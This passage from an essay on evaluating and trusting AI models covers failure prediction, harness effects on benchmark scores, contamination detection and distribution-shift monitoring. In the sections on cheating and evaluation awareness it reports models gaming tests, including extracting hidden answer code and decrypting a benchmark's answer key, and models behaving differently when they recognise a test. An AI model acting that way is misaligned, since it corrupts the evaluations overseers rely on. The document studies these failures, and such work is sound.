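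Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) explain in *PredictaBoard* why being able to predict a model's failures could matter more than a small gain in accuracy. One self-driving system might always detect pedestrians by day but often miss them at night, while another makes fewer mistakes overall but at random. The first may be safer, because the driver knows when to take over.

PredictaBoard is a benchmark for pairs of a language model and an assessor. The assessor predicts whether the model will answer correctly, without using the model's answer. This avoids paying for answers that will probably be wrong, and a persuasive wrong answer can't mislead the assessor. But the assessor also can't detect an obvious mistake in a finished draft, so the firm would still want a lawyer to read the replies.

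To score a pair, Pacchiardi and colleagues use an accuracy-rejection curve. Suppose a model answers ten questions and the assessor gives each a probability of success (all numbers invented):

| Assessor's probability | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

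If the user rejects no questions, the model is right on seven of ten, or 70 percent. If she rejects every question below 0.5, she keeps seven, and the model is right on six, or 86 percent. If she rejects every question below 0.75, she keeps four, and the model is right on all four. The curve plots accuracy on the remaining questions against the share rejected. Accuracy can dip before rising again, as it does here with five questions left, when it is 80 percent.

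The predictably valid region is the largest share of questions the user can keep while the error rate stays within a chosen limit. Here it is 70 percent for an error limit of 20 percent, and 40 percent for a limit of 10 percent. If the assessor guessed at random, the expected accuracy would stay at 70 percent however many questions the user rejected. In real use, the firm would have to choose its cut-off on one set of questions and check it on another, because a cut-off that works well on ten particular questions may do so largely by chance.

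Pacchiardi and colleagues tried 12 simple assessors on each of 41 language models, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. The assessors worked from numerical representations of the text. Most were slightly better or worse than guessing, and only a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The best language model was already right 75 percent of the time, so the best pairs of model and assessor could easily keep a good share of the questions at an error limit of 20 percent. At a limit of 10 percent the share dropped sharply, and at limits stricter than 5 percent it was close to zero for every assessor.

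The researchers then tested the same assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The predictably valid regions were smaller, and different pairs performed best. A firm that chose the best pair on one kind of question could therefore find another pair better for its own work.

These results look much worse than those of Zhou and colleagues, whose word-embedding predictor reached 0.81 on familiar tasks using broadly similar information. The mix of questions probably explains part of the difference. Suppose half the questions come from an easy task on which the model succeeds 95 percent of the time, and half from a hard task on which it succeeds 20 percent of the time (again invented). An assessor that recognizes only the task has an AUROC of about 0.88, although it can't separate likely successes from likely failures within either task. Zhou's 63 tasks vary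 greatly in difficulty, whereas MMLU-Pro is a single benchmark. An AUROC from a varied collection is relevant if the firm wants to know which kinds of work to give the model, but the discouraging PredictaBoard results are a better guide if it wants to know which of two hundred similar letters will contain a mistake.

These 12 assessors were basic, and better ones may be possible. None of them used the language model's internal activity as it processes a question, though PredictaBoard allows this.

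### Asking the model

Asking the language model whether it can do the job would take much less work. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 31 tables of data from fields such as medicine, finance and transport. The researchers wrote out each row as text and asked the model a question with two possible answers about a missing column, such as whether a patient has diabetes. The model received no solved examples, which is what "zero-shot" means. The probability it gave to one of the answers served as a risk score. The researchers also hid other columns and asked about those, which brought the total to 316 tasks.

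Performance varied widely. For GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, the AUROC was above 0.9 on some tasks and no better than guessing on others. The researchers looked for signs that would distinguish tasks with a high AUROC from those with a low one without using any correct answers.

Describing each task to the model and asking it to predict its own AUROC or rate its confidence worked poorly. The smaller models' replies were unrelated to their actual performance. GPT-4o's replies were somewhat related to its performance, but they were weaker evidence than its behavior on the rows themselves. In a 2022 study, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, those predictions were satisfactory on familiar tasks but not on new ones.

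The spread of a model's risk scores was the most useful sign of how well it would do on a task. If a model gives four patients scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.4. If it gives them 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the model is hardly distinguishing between them. Across the 31 original tasks, this measure accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in AUROC for GPT-4o and 27 percent for a small Llama model. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC averaged 0.72 overall and 0.84 on tasks where its scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4.

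A wide spread doesn't guarantee success, since a model can separate people confidently on the wrong basis, and the study found clear exceptions. Ren and colleagues recommend using the measure to decide which tasks are worth testing properly, but not as a substitute for labeled data when the stakes are high. All the tables were public, so the models may have been trained on some of them, and the measure might work less well on a company's private records.

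The model's confidence scores for single rows were badly calibrated, and on many tasks they were consistently too high or too low. But predictions with scores near 0 or 1 were usually more accurate than those with scores near the middle, so a user could have a person check the less certain rows. The scores were a worse guide to mistakes on tasks where the model did badly, so a user who doesn't know whether the model suits a task can't safely rely on them.

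### Success on neighboring tasks

Ren and colleagues found that a model's average performance at predicting other columns of a table was a poor predictor of its performance on the column of interest. This was true of every model they tried. The firm would be making a similar inference if it assumed that a model that summarizes leases well understands leases, and so will handle tenants' disputes about them.

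Differences between columns of the same table accounted for 81 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUROC, and differences between tables accounted for only 19 percent. A model could do very well on one question about a group of patients and no better than guessing on another about the same patients.

Part of this has nothing to do with the model's skill, because some columns are hard to predict by any method. When the researchers divided each AUROC by that of a conventional model trained on labeled data, the share explained by the table rose to 53 percent. Language models therefore seem to be better at some subjects than others. But the actual error rate matters to a user, whether the cause is the model or the difficulty of the question. The law firm's good lease summaries are some reason to try the model on disputes, but they are weak evidence that its replies will be good enough.

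### How people generalize from a few answers

In practice, people usually decide what to use a language model for by trying it a few times. Vafa and colleagues call the step from observed answers to expectations about other questions the human generalization function. It matters for trust because it helps determine which questions the model will receive. If h(x | f) is the probability that people give model f the question x, and t(x, f(x)) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then the model's performance in use is

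Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here, unlike in an ordinary benchmark, the questions depend on the model, so a better model can do worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model learns to give it only arithmetic, and it is always right. A user who sees the second do multivariable calculus assumes that it can do all mathematics. If she then gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, it gets 200 right and 100 wrong, for an accuracy of 67 percent, although it can answer everything the first model can.

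Whether she is worse off depends on how harmful a mistake is. If each right answer counts as a gain of 1 and each wrong answer as a loss of c, she gains 100 from the first model and 200 − 100c from the second, so the second is worse for her if c is greater than 1. The value of c might be close to zero for brainstorming, but it could be 20 for advice that a tenant acts on.

To find out how people generalize, the researchers ran an online survey with questions from 79 benchmark tasks and collected 18,972 responses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how the model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. Most random pairs of questions led nobody to revise their estimate, so the researchers used a small language model to look for pairs that would. Given the text of the two questions and whether the model had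 answered the observed one correctly, they could predict fairly well when people would change their estimates, which suggests that people generalize in consistent ways.

They then used these predictions to work out which questions people would give to various language models. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but could do worse than smaller ones when mistakes mattered a lot, because a few good answers from a large model led people to expect too much of it. These results were calculated from survey answers about an unnamed model, without observing people at work. Someone who has used the same model daily for a year may have learned where it fails.

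Pacchiardi and colleagues report that in a forecasting challenge Nicholas Carlini published in 2024, people were only marginally better than random guessing at predicting whether GPT-4 would succeed. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), which they also cite, found that a model's success on difficult questions doesn't guarantee success on easy ones, even in the same subject. People who can answer the difficult questions can usually answer the easy ones too. For example, a lawyer who can explain an obscure rule about service charges can almost certainly add up the charges, so a law firm partner who sees a language model explain the rule may not think to check its addition.

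Good summaries may encourage the law firm's staff to give the model other work that nobody has tested. The firm could record what staff ask the model and test it on a random sample of those requests, or have the software refuse requests outside the tested uses. It could also choose test questions from the tasks where staff feel most certain that the model will succeed, because they are least likely to check those answers.

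### The software around the model

A prediction about a model can also fail because the software around the model has changed. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and is scored on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs. People can solve all the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for the same model on the same day.

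The difference came from the harness, the program that passes each state of the game to the model and returns its moves. In the Standard harness, the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

The two headline scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. In the full results, this setting affects the score a lot in one harness and very little in the other.

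| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect from the same two features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

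According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing scores across the two is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made this mistake in its own coverage. Astra's comparable score was 62.7 percent, which is still a large improvement.

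Shen's contract allows for this because his f is the whole system, not just the trained model. For a language model, the firm should therefore record the model's version, the reasoning setting, the standing instructions, any tools the model can use, and how the software stores earlier parts of a conversation. If the firm tests the model through a programming interface but its lawyers use it through a chat application, the lawyers are using a different f from the one the firm tested, even if both products have the same name.

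Zhou and colleagues ran their models without standing instructions, capped the length of the answers and set o1 to low reasoning effort, so their ability profiles describe the models under those conditions. If the firm's software lets the model search its files and reason for longer, the model may succeed at tasks where its profile predicts failure. An assessor trained on the old results would then need new ones from the firm's own system.

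## Whether tests of behavior are enough evidence

Hospital B and the law firm know their models only by running them and scoring the outputs. Shen argues that anyone who can do this freely can get enough evidence to judge whether to trust a model. Jacovi and colleagues also recognize trust based on a model's reasoning, and they set conditions that a test must meet before its results can support trust.

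### When a test is trustworthy

According to Jacovi and colleagues, a test on data rests on three assumptions:

- The data represent real use, with correct labels and a realistic mix of cases.
- Any shift over time is negligible.
- The metric captures the contract, so a model passes if it can keep the contract and fails if it can't.

Hospital B's random sample of recent X-rays represents its current patients well, provided the radiologists' diagnoses are right. The hospital can only assume that next year's patients will be similar. Its metric is flawed, because a system that always answers "no pneumonia" could pass. The validity of the test depends on how well these assumptions hold.

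A tester can design a test set for a particular contract, such as equal performance across groups, but test sets seldom match real use. Data from actual use are realistic, but the tester can't choose the cases and may lack the correct answers. A user can also rely on an expert's opinion of the model, but then has to trust the expert.

### Shen's ladder of model access

Shen ranks people's access to a model by the questions it lets them answer.

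| Level | Access | Questions the person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She doesn't know the model exists | None |
| 1 | She knows about it but can run it only to a limited extent | What do its inputs and outputs look like? |
| 2 | She can run it at will but can't see inside | How well does it perform on any task and data? |
| 3 | She can run it at will and see how it works | What has it learned, and how does it reach its decisions? |

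Shen argues that level 2 is sufficient. Judging trust means estimating how a model will perform on the contract's data and tasks. Someone who can run the model on any data can gather evidence about that, so she doesn't need to see inside it. Shen points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker, but gradually learn to rely on the device.

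He argues that level 2 is also necessary by imagining someone who can see inside a model but can't run it. Reading the code may be enough for a simple program, but programmers insist on testing complex ones. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned about one of his own programs, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." Medicine likewise requires trials of a new drug, however good the theory behind it.

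### What the argument establishes

The claim that tests of behavior are enough evidence follows mostly from Shen's definitions. A contract's tasks measure only behavior, so two models that give the same output for every input satisfy the same contracts, whatever happens inside them, and no experiment could refute this.

But the definitions don't guarantee that the tester has the right inputs. Level 2 access lets hospital B run the classifier on any X-ray it has, but not on those it will take next year, and doesn't supply the correct diagnoses. Shen admits that judging trust this way can take enormous effort. Whether a tester can obtain inputs that match real use is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between X-rays and conversations.

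Shen's claim that testing a model's behavior is necessary for trust is also empirical, and it is weaker than his paper's title suggests. He accepts that knowing a model's internals can be enough when the model and contract are simple, and claims only that it is not enough for many real problems.

Intrinsic trust, in Jacovi's sense, requires the user to have a view of how the decision should be made. A layperson who doesn't know how to diagnose pneumonia can follow every step of a small decision tree and still have no intrinsic trust in it. But that view can be about a single detail. A radiologist may know only that the mark a portable scanner leaves in the corner of an X-ray shouldn't affect the diagnosis. If an inspection showed that the classifier relied on that mark, she would have good reason to distrust it before anyone tested it at another hospital.

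Shen accepts such evidence. He gives the example of a classifier that identifies chocolate sauce by the spoon in the picture, and so will probably fail when there is no spoon. He thinks inspection can reveal faults with little data but can't establish that a model will perform well. An explanation may also misrepresent the model, so the user has to decide whether to trust the explanation. Shen cites experiments in which people relied more on a transparent model than on a black box even when the transparent one performed worse.

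The two accounts are therefore closer than they seem. For Jacovi and colleagues, a view about reasoning is relevant only if it helps to uphold the contract, and for Shen, a discovery about reasoning is evidence if it helps predict behavior. How much inspection adds to tests of behavior depends on how badly those tests fail Jacovi's conditions.

### Test items in the training data

A language model may have trained on the same questions that a benchmark uses to test it, which is called contamination. Its score then doesn't represent real use, because users mostly ask new questions. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods of detecting contamination on 25 models:

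- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect texts with similar texts the model has not seen. If the model predicts the suspect texts better, it probably trained on them.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference makes its own comparison texts by having a small model write new endings for real passages.
- CoDeC places another item from the same data set before each text. This usually helps a model predict the text, so if it doesn't help, the model has probably already learned the data set.

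Counting inconclusive verdicts as wrong, only 201 of 335 (60 percent) were right. On the Pythia models, whose training data are public, CoDeC reported contamination every time, so it was right in only half the cases. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 12 of 32 cases when it had 2,000 texts per data set, about the size of a benchmark. It was right in 23 of 32 when its generator was trained on far more data.

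LLM Dataset Inference did best on the Pythia models, with 28 of 32 correct. But on three sizes of OLMo 2, another open model, it always wrongly reported that two benchmarks had been used for training. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the suspect and comparison texts differed in difficulty or style. If so, distribution shift caused the audit's errors, and it can cause errors in tests of the model itself too. The researchers used default settings and open models of up to 27 billion parameters, so careful tuning or larger models might give different results.

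They conclude that open records of the training data are still the best evidence. Contamination doesn't refute Shen, because someone who can run a model at will can write new questions, and the law firm can use recent unpublished leases. But contamination is a good reason to doubt a developer's scores on public benchmarks.

### Scores earned by cheating

A model can also score well by cheating. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon on software tasks. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

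METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
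| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them as failures may underestimate its ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

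In this case, the metric doesn't capture the contract. A milder version could occur at the law firm if a program checked only whether each lease summary contained the right renewal date, because a summary that listed every date in the lease would pass. Shen could reply that the firm should define the task so that such a summary fails. But a tester can fail only the cheating she detects, and METR's lower figure depends on the cheating attempts METR caught. METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text the model generates while working towards an answer.

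Anyone who relies on METR's judgment also has to trust METR. OpenAI had to approve the post and had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

Recognizing a test can lead a model to cheat on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 taking a web-search benchmark of 1,266 problems. In two cases, after ordinary searches failed, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It tried this on 16 other occasions.

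### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Heidari and colleagues report that Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that models mentioned being tested more often as reinforcement learning went on. The increase was large after reinforcement learning to improve the models' abilities, even without training against scheming (secretly pursuing other goals).

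*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can recognize tests when asked to. For each of 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, the models answered questions such as whether the record probably came from a benchmark. The AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. It rose with each new release from the same company, from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's models and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than any OpenAI model in the study.

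Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models recognize without a prompt. This assumes the models answer honestly, which the study did not test. The records of real use also came from public collections, which may differ from the conversations companies handle.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a lower limit on how often it recognizes a test, because it can recognize one without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues had another language model score six open models' answers to an honesty test for mentions of being tested. On a scale from 0 to 3, at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers scored zero. But when the judge used a scale from 0 to 100, more than half the answers from the fine-tuned Olmo models scored above zero, compared with about 3 to 6 percent on the shorter scale.

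Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which inserting or removing statements about being tested had little effect on open models' answers. It also cites the study by Schoen and colleagues, in which similar changes to a model's reasoning affected how often it took covert actions. Heidari and colleagues cite another study, in which awareness of being tested made one open model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. They also describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

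### A shift the model can detect

If a model can tell tests from real use, the test inputs must differ from the real ones. This is covariate shift, like a change of scanner, except that the model's behavior can depend on whether someone is testing it.

Suppose a language model gives harmful advice in 5 percent of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. Suppose also that it classifies each kind correctly 90 percent of the time (these numbers are invented). It mistakes 10 percent of test conversations for real ones, so the measured rate of harmful advice is 0.5 percent. In real use the rate is 4.5 percent, nine times as high. Testing more conversations of the same kind would make the 0.5 percent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4.5 percent.

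The bound on how much accuracy can change under shift also applies to the rate of any behavior:

|rate in tests − rate in use| ≤ d(test inputs, real inputs)

If the two kinds of input were identically distributed, the distance d would be zero and the rates would have to match. An AUROC of 0.89 is possible only if d is at least 0.53, so the bound would allow a difference of 53 percentage points or more. The bound doesn't show that such a difference is likely. Some of the distance in Li's collection may come from subject matter, which a careful tester could match to real use.

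A model's ability to recognize tests also makes a good result harder to interpret. If a badly behaved model would recognize a test and pass it, and a well-behaved model would pass too, then a pass is no evidence of which kind the model is. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was obvious enough to detect. If a later model showed much less misbehavior, METR might worry that training had taught the model to avoid detection, and METR argues that ordinary testing before release couldn't rule this out.

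### What a model's internals add

A model's internal activity can show a difference between tests and real use that its answers don't mention. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts that were alike except that one told the model it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. At each layer of the model, they calculated

v = average of [a(real-user prompt) − a(evaluator prompt)]

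where a is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at the end of the prompt. They then measured how far the activity on new prompts pointed in the direction v. At the best layer, this separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models.

But the measure barely predicted whether a model mentioned being tested. For most of the models, it did no better than a random direction. The models may have recognized tests without mentioning them, or the measure may partly reflect something else, such as the format of the questions.

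Researchers can also steer a model by changing its internal activity while it runs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its code in tests but not in real use. Steering it towards behaving as it would in real use made it add type hints less often in tests. This is useful evidence that steering can work, because the researchers knew how the model should behave outside tests, but they had trained that difference into it deliberately.

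*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, the model became more likely to misbehave in some of them. Some of its good behavior therefore seems to have depended on recognizing the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about the same experiment, explains that some of the suppressed features represented fake or suspicious content. But those features might also help a model notice real wrongdoing, so suppressing them could cause misbehavior that would not occur in ordinary use.

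### How Shen could reply

Shen could point out that recognizing a test is a behavior. Li and colleagues measured this recognition from the models' answers alone, so level 2 access was enough. A tester can also change details that might reveal a test and check whether the model's behavior changes.

He could also appeal to determinism. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a tester who gives it real inputs will see the same outputs it would give in real use, because nothing in those inputs shows that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, takes a similar approach and argues that simulating real use avoids some limits of traditional tests, such as covering too narrow a range of uses.

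This works well for hospital B, because its X-rays don't depend on the classifier. Conversations are harder to reproduce because they contain the model's own earlier replies. One method takes a real conversation with an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that the older model's style still affected how much the conversation looked like a test, even after they replaced up to nine messages. A model that searches files or runs programs also affects what it sees next, so a tester can't know all the real inputs in advance.

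Finally, Shen could classify findings about a model's internals as behavior certificates. Steering changes the model, so applying the result to the original assumes that the change reproduced the conditions of real use. Someone has to run the model to check that assumption, which supports his claim that interpretability is not sufficient. His claim that interpretability is unnecessary also remains true in principle, but a tester who can't reproduce real use may have no better evidence than the model's internals.

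The law firm probably can't get that evidence, because companies seldom let customers inspect their leading models. It can have lawyers check a random sample of the model's real conversations, which avoids the difference between tests and use. But the lawyers would find harmful advice only after the model had given it.

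## Detecting shift in unlabelled data and estimating what it costs

Expert labels are slow and expensive to get, but unlabelled inputs are plentiful. Hospital B's radiologists have diagnosed only 400 images for the test, while its scanners produce hundreds more every week. The unlabelled images can show whether B's data differ from A's. They can sometimes also indicate whether the classifier is less accurate at B, but only under an assumption that B can't check without labels.

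### Testing whether two samples differ

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a test that trains a second classifier to tell the samples apart. Hospital B would take 400 images from each hospital and label each image with its source. It would train the new classifier on a random half of the images to predict the hospital, then measure its accuracy on the other 400. If the two hospitals' images had the same distribution, the accuracy would be close to 50 percent, with a standard error of √(0.25/400), or 2.5 points. An accuracy of 56 percent would be 2.4 standard errors higher, which would happen by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 tests.

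An accuracy near 50 percent is weaker evidence, because the second classifier may have had too few examples to learn the difference. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that this test can't use the whole sample to measure accuracy, which makes it a poor choice for small data sets.

A kernel test needs no second classifier. It uses a function k(x, y) that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones, and compares the average similarity within each hospital with the average similarity between them:

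MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × (average k between A and B)

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test compares images from two hospitals by adding the average similarity within each hospital and subtracting twice the average similarity between them. If the averages are 0.6 within each hospital and 0.5 between them (invented numbers), the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. It would be close to zero if the two distributions were the same. To check whether 0.2 is larger than chance would produce, the tester shuffles the hospital names among the images many times and recalculates the result each time.

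Kernel tests lose power when each input has many numbers, and an X-ray has millions of pixels. Testers therefore usually summarize the images first, and the model's own output is a convenient summary. Lipton and colleagues compared how often a classifier predicted each class on old and new data. Under pure label shift, any change in the disease rate changes the mix of predictions, provided the classifier flags ill patients at a different rate from healthy ones.

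Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, extended the idea from answers to probabilities, which they compared with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 70 percent of A's images get a pneumonia probability below 0.2, compared with 58 percent of B's, and the gap is smaller at every other probability. The statistic is then 0.12. With 400 images from each hospital, chance would produce a gap above about 0.096 only 5 percent of the time, so the test would detect a shift. A model with K classes needs K such tests, so the tester divides the 5 percent by K to limit false alarms.

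Rabanser and colleagues simulated many shifts in two collections of small images, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing some images from one class. The table gives the share of these shifts that each test detected for each number of new images available. They ran the kernel tests on at most 1,000 images because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of images.

| Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
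|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Second classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Kernel test on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Kernel test on images compressed by an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |

The test on the model's probabilities did best overall, and hospital B already has those probabilities. But the size of the shift mattered more than the choice of test. Using the test on probabilities, Rabanser and colleagues detected 54 percent of the large shifts from 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of the small ones. Removing images of one class, a kind of label shift, was especially hard to detect. They detected such removals 7 percent of the time with 200 images and 70 percent of the time with 10,000. A winter rise in pneumonia at hospital B could therefore go unnoticed for weeks.

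No test on unlabeled images can detect a change that doesn't affect the images. If doctors at B began to diagnose pneumonia more readily, the correct answers would change, but the images and the classifier's outputs would stay the same.

### Shifts that do no harm

A detected shift may not affect a model's accuracy. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and treated photographs from the other side as the new data. The tests correctly detected a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photographs. They also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that was supposed to have been split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, which made no important difference to accuracy either.

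With enough data, a two-sample test will detect almost any difference, however small. Two hospitals never have identical patients and scanners, so hospital B would almost certainly get a positive result if it ran the test on 10,000 images, but it would learn little about whether the model was less accurate there. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting shift in models that predict from tabular data, also distinguishes a difference in distribution from a loss of accuracy. It reports harmless shifts in two data sets, one on incomes and one on hospital readmissions of diabetes patients.

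To check whether the shift is harmful, the hospital can ask a radiologist to diagnose the images that the second classifier rates most likely to come from B. If the pneumonia classifier is right about nearly all of them, the shift is probably harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found that this worked in their experiments when they labelled between one in a hundred and one in a thousand of the images. Because the images aren't a random sample, the result can warn of a harmful shift but doesn't replace an estimate of the pneumonia classifier's accuracy on B.

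Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, propose reproducing the shift on data that already have labels, which requires knowing what caused it. Suppose the images at hospital B become darker. If a software update changed the contrast, the hospital can darken its 400 labeled images in the same way and measure the model's accuracy again. If the hospital has started to admit heavier patients, whose X-rays are harder to expose well, it should instead give more weight to the heavier patients among the 400. The right repair also depends on the cause, because the hospital can undo a software update. In their experiments on real data with simulated faults, separating changes in the population from faults in the data generally gave better estimates of both current performance and how much a repair would help.

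### A test that responds only to harmful shift

Ideally, an alarm would go off only when accuracy falls. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to achieve this by looking for disagreement among variants of the same model. Their method has three steps:

1. In training, the last layer of the network learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. The main model averages over the range, and each draw from it gives a slightly different variant.
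2. The developer takes many batches of held-out images. For each batch, she draws a number of variants, counts how often each one's answers differ from the main model's, and records the highest rate.
3. In use, the hospital does the same with a batch of new images and raises an alarm if the highest rate exceeds 95 percent of the recorded ones.

For example, if the highest rate was below 12 percent in 95 percent of the held-out batches and is 18 percent in the new one, the alarm goes off. The reasoning is that the variants agree wherever the training examples determine the answer. If B's images are darker but the shadows on the lungs look the same, the variants should still agree and the alarm should not go off. If the training examples don't determine the answer for B's images, the variants diverge and the main model may be wrong.

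The alarm is set so that its false-alarm rate is about 5 percent when nothing has changed. The claim that it responds to harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones depends on assumptions about the shift and the correct answers. These assumptions could fail for a classifier that relies on the mark from A's portable scanner. If every variant relies on the mark too, they could all call an ill patient at B healthy, and there would be no disagreement to detect.

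Nguyen and colleagues report that their method raises few false alarms on harmless shifts and detects harmful ones at rates competitive with other methods. Their tests included the WILDS tumor slides and hospital records used to predict death within 14 days. The method doesn't need the training data once the model is in use, so hospital A wouldn't have to share its patients' images. But the supplier would have to build it into the classifier from the start.

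### Monitoring over time

Hospital B will want to repeat its checks, but each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. If it tests for a shift every week at the 5 percent level and nothing changes all year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 percent. After a few false alarms, the staff would probably start ignoring the test results.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a monitor that Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced in 2022 to control this. It needs some labels in every period. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the expected losses in each period, the running risk after t periods is their average:

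running risk = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_t) / t

The hospital calculates a lower limit L_t for the running risk and an upper limit U₀ for the original risk, and raises an alarm when

L_t > U₀ + tolerance

The lower limit is set low enough to hold in all periods at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. This requires the loss to lie between 0 and 1 and the labeled cases to be independent random draws from each period, but it requires no assumption about how the data change.

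The guarantee makes the monitor slow. Suppose the loss is the error rate, which was 6 percent on 2,000 labeled images at hospital A (the sample size is invented). With a 2.5 percent chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality adds

√(ln 40 / (2 × 2,000)) ≈ 0.03

so the upper limit is about 9 percent. If the tolerance is 4 points, the alarm goes off only when the hospital is confident that the running error rate exceeds 13 percent, although the contract allows only 10. Hospital B would do better to leave out hospital A and compare the lower limit directly with 10 percent.

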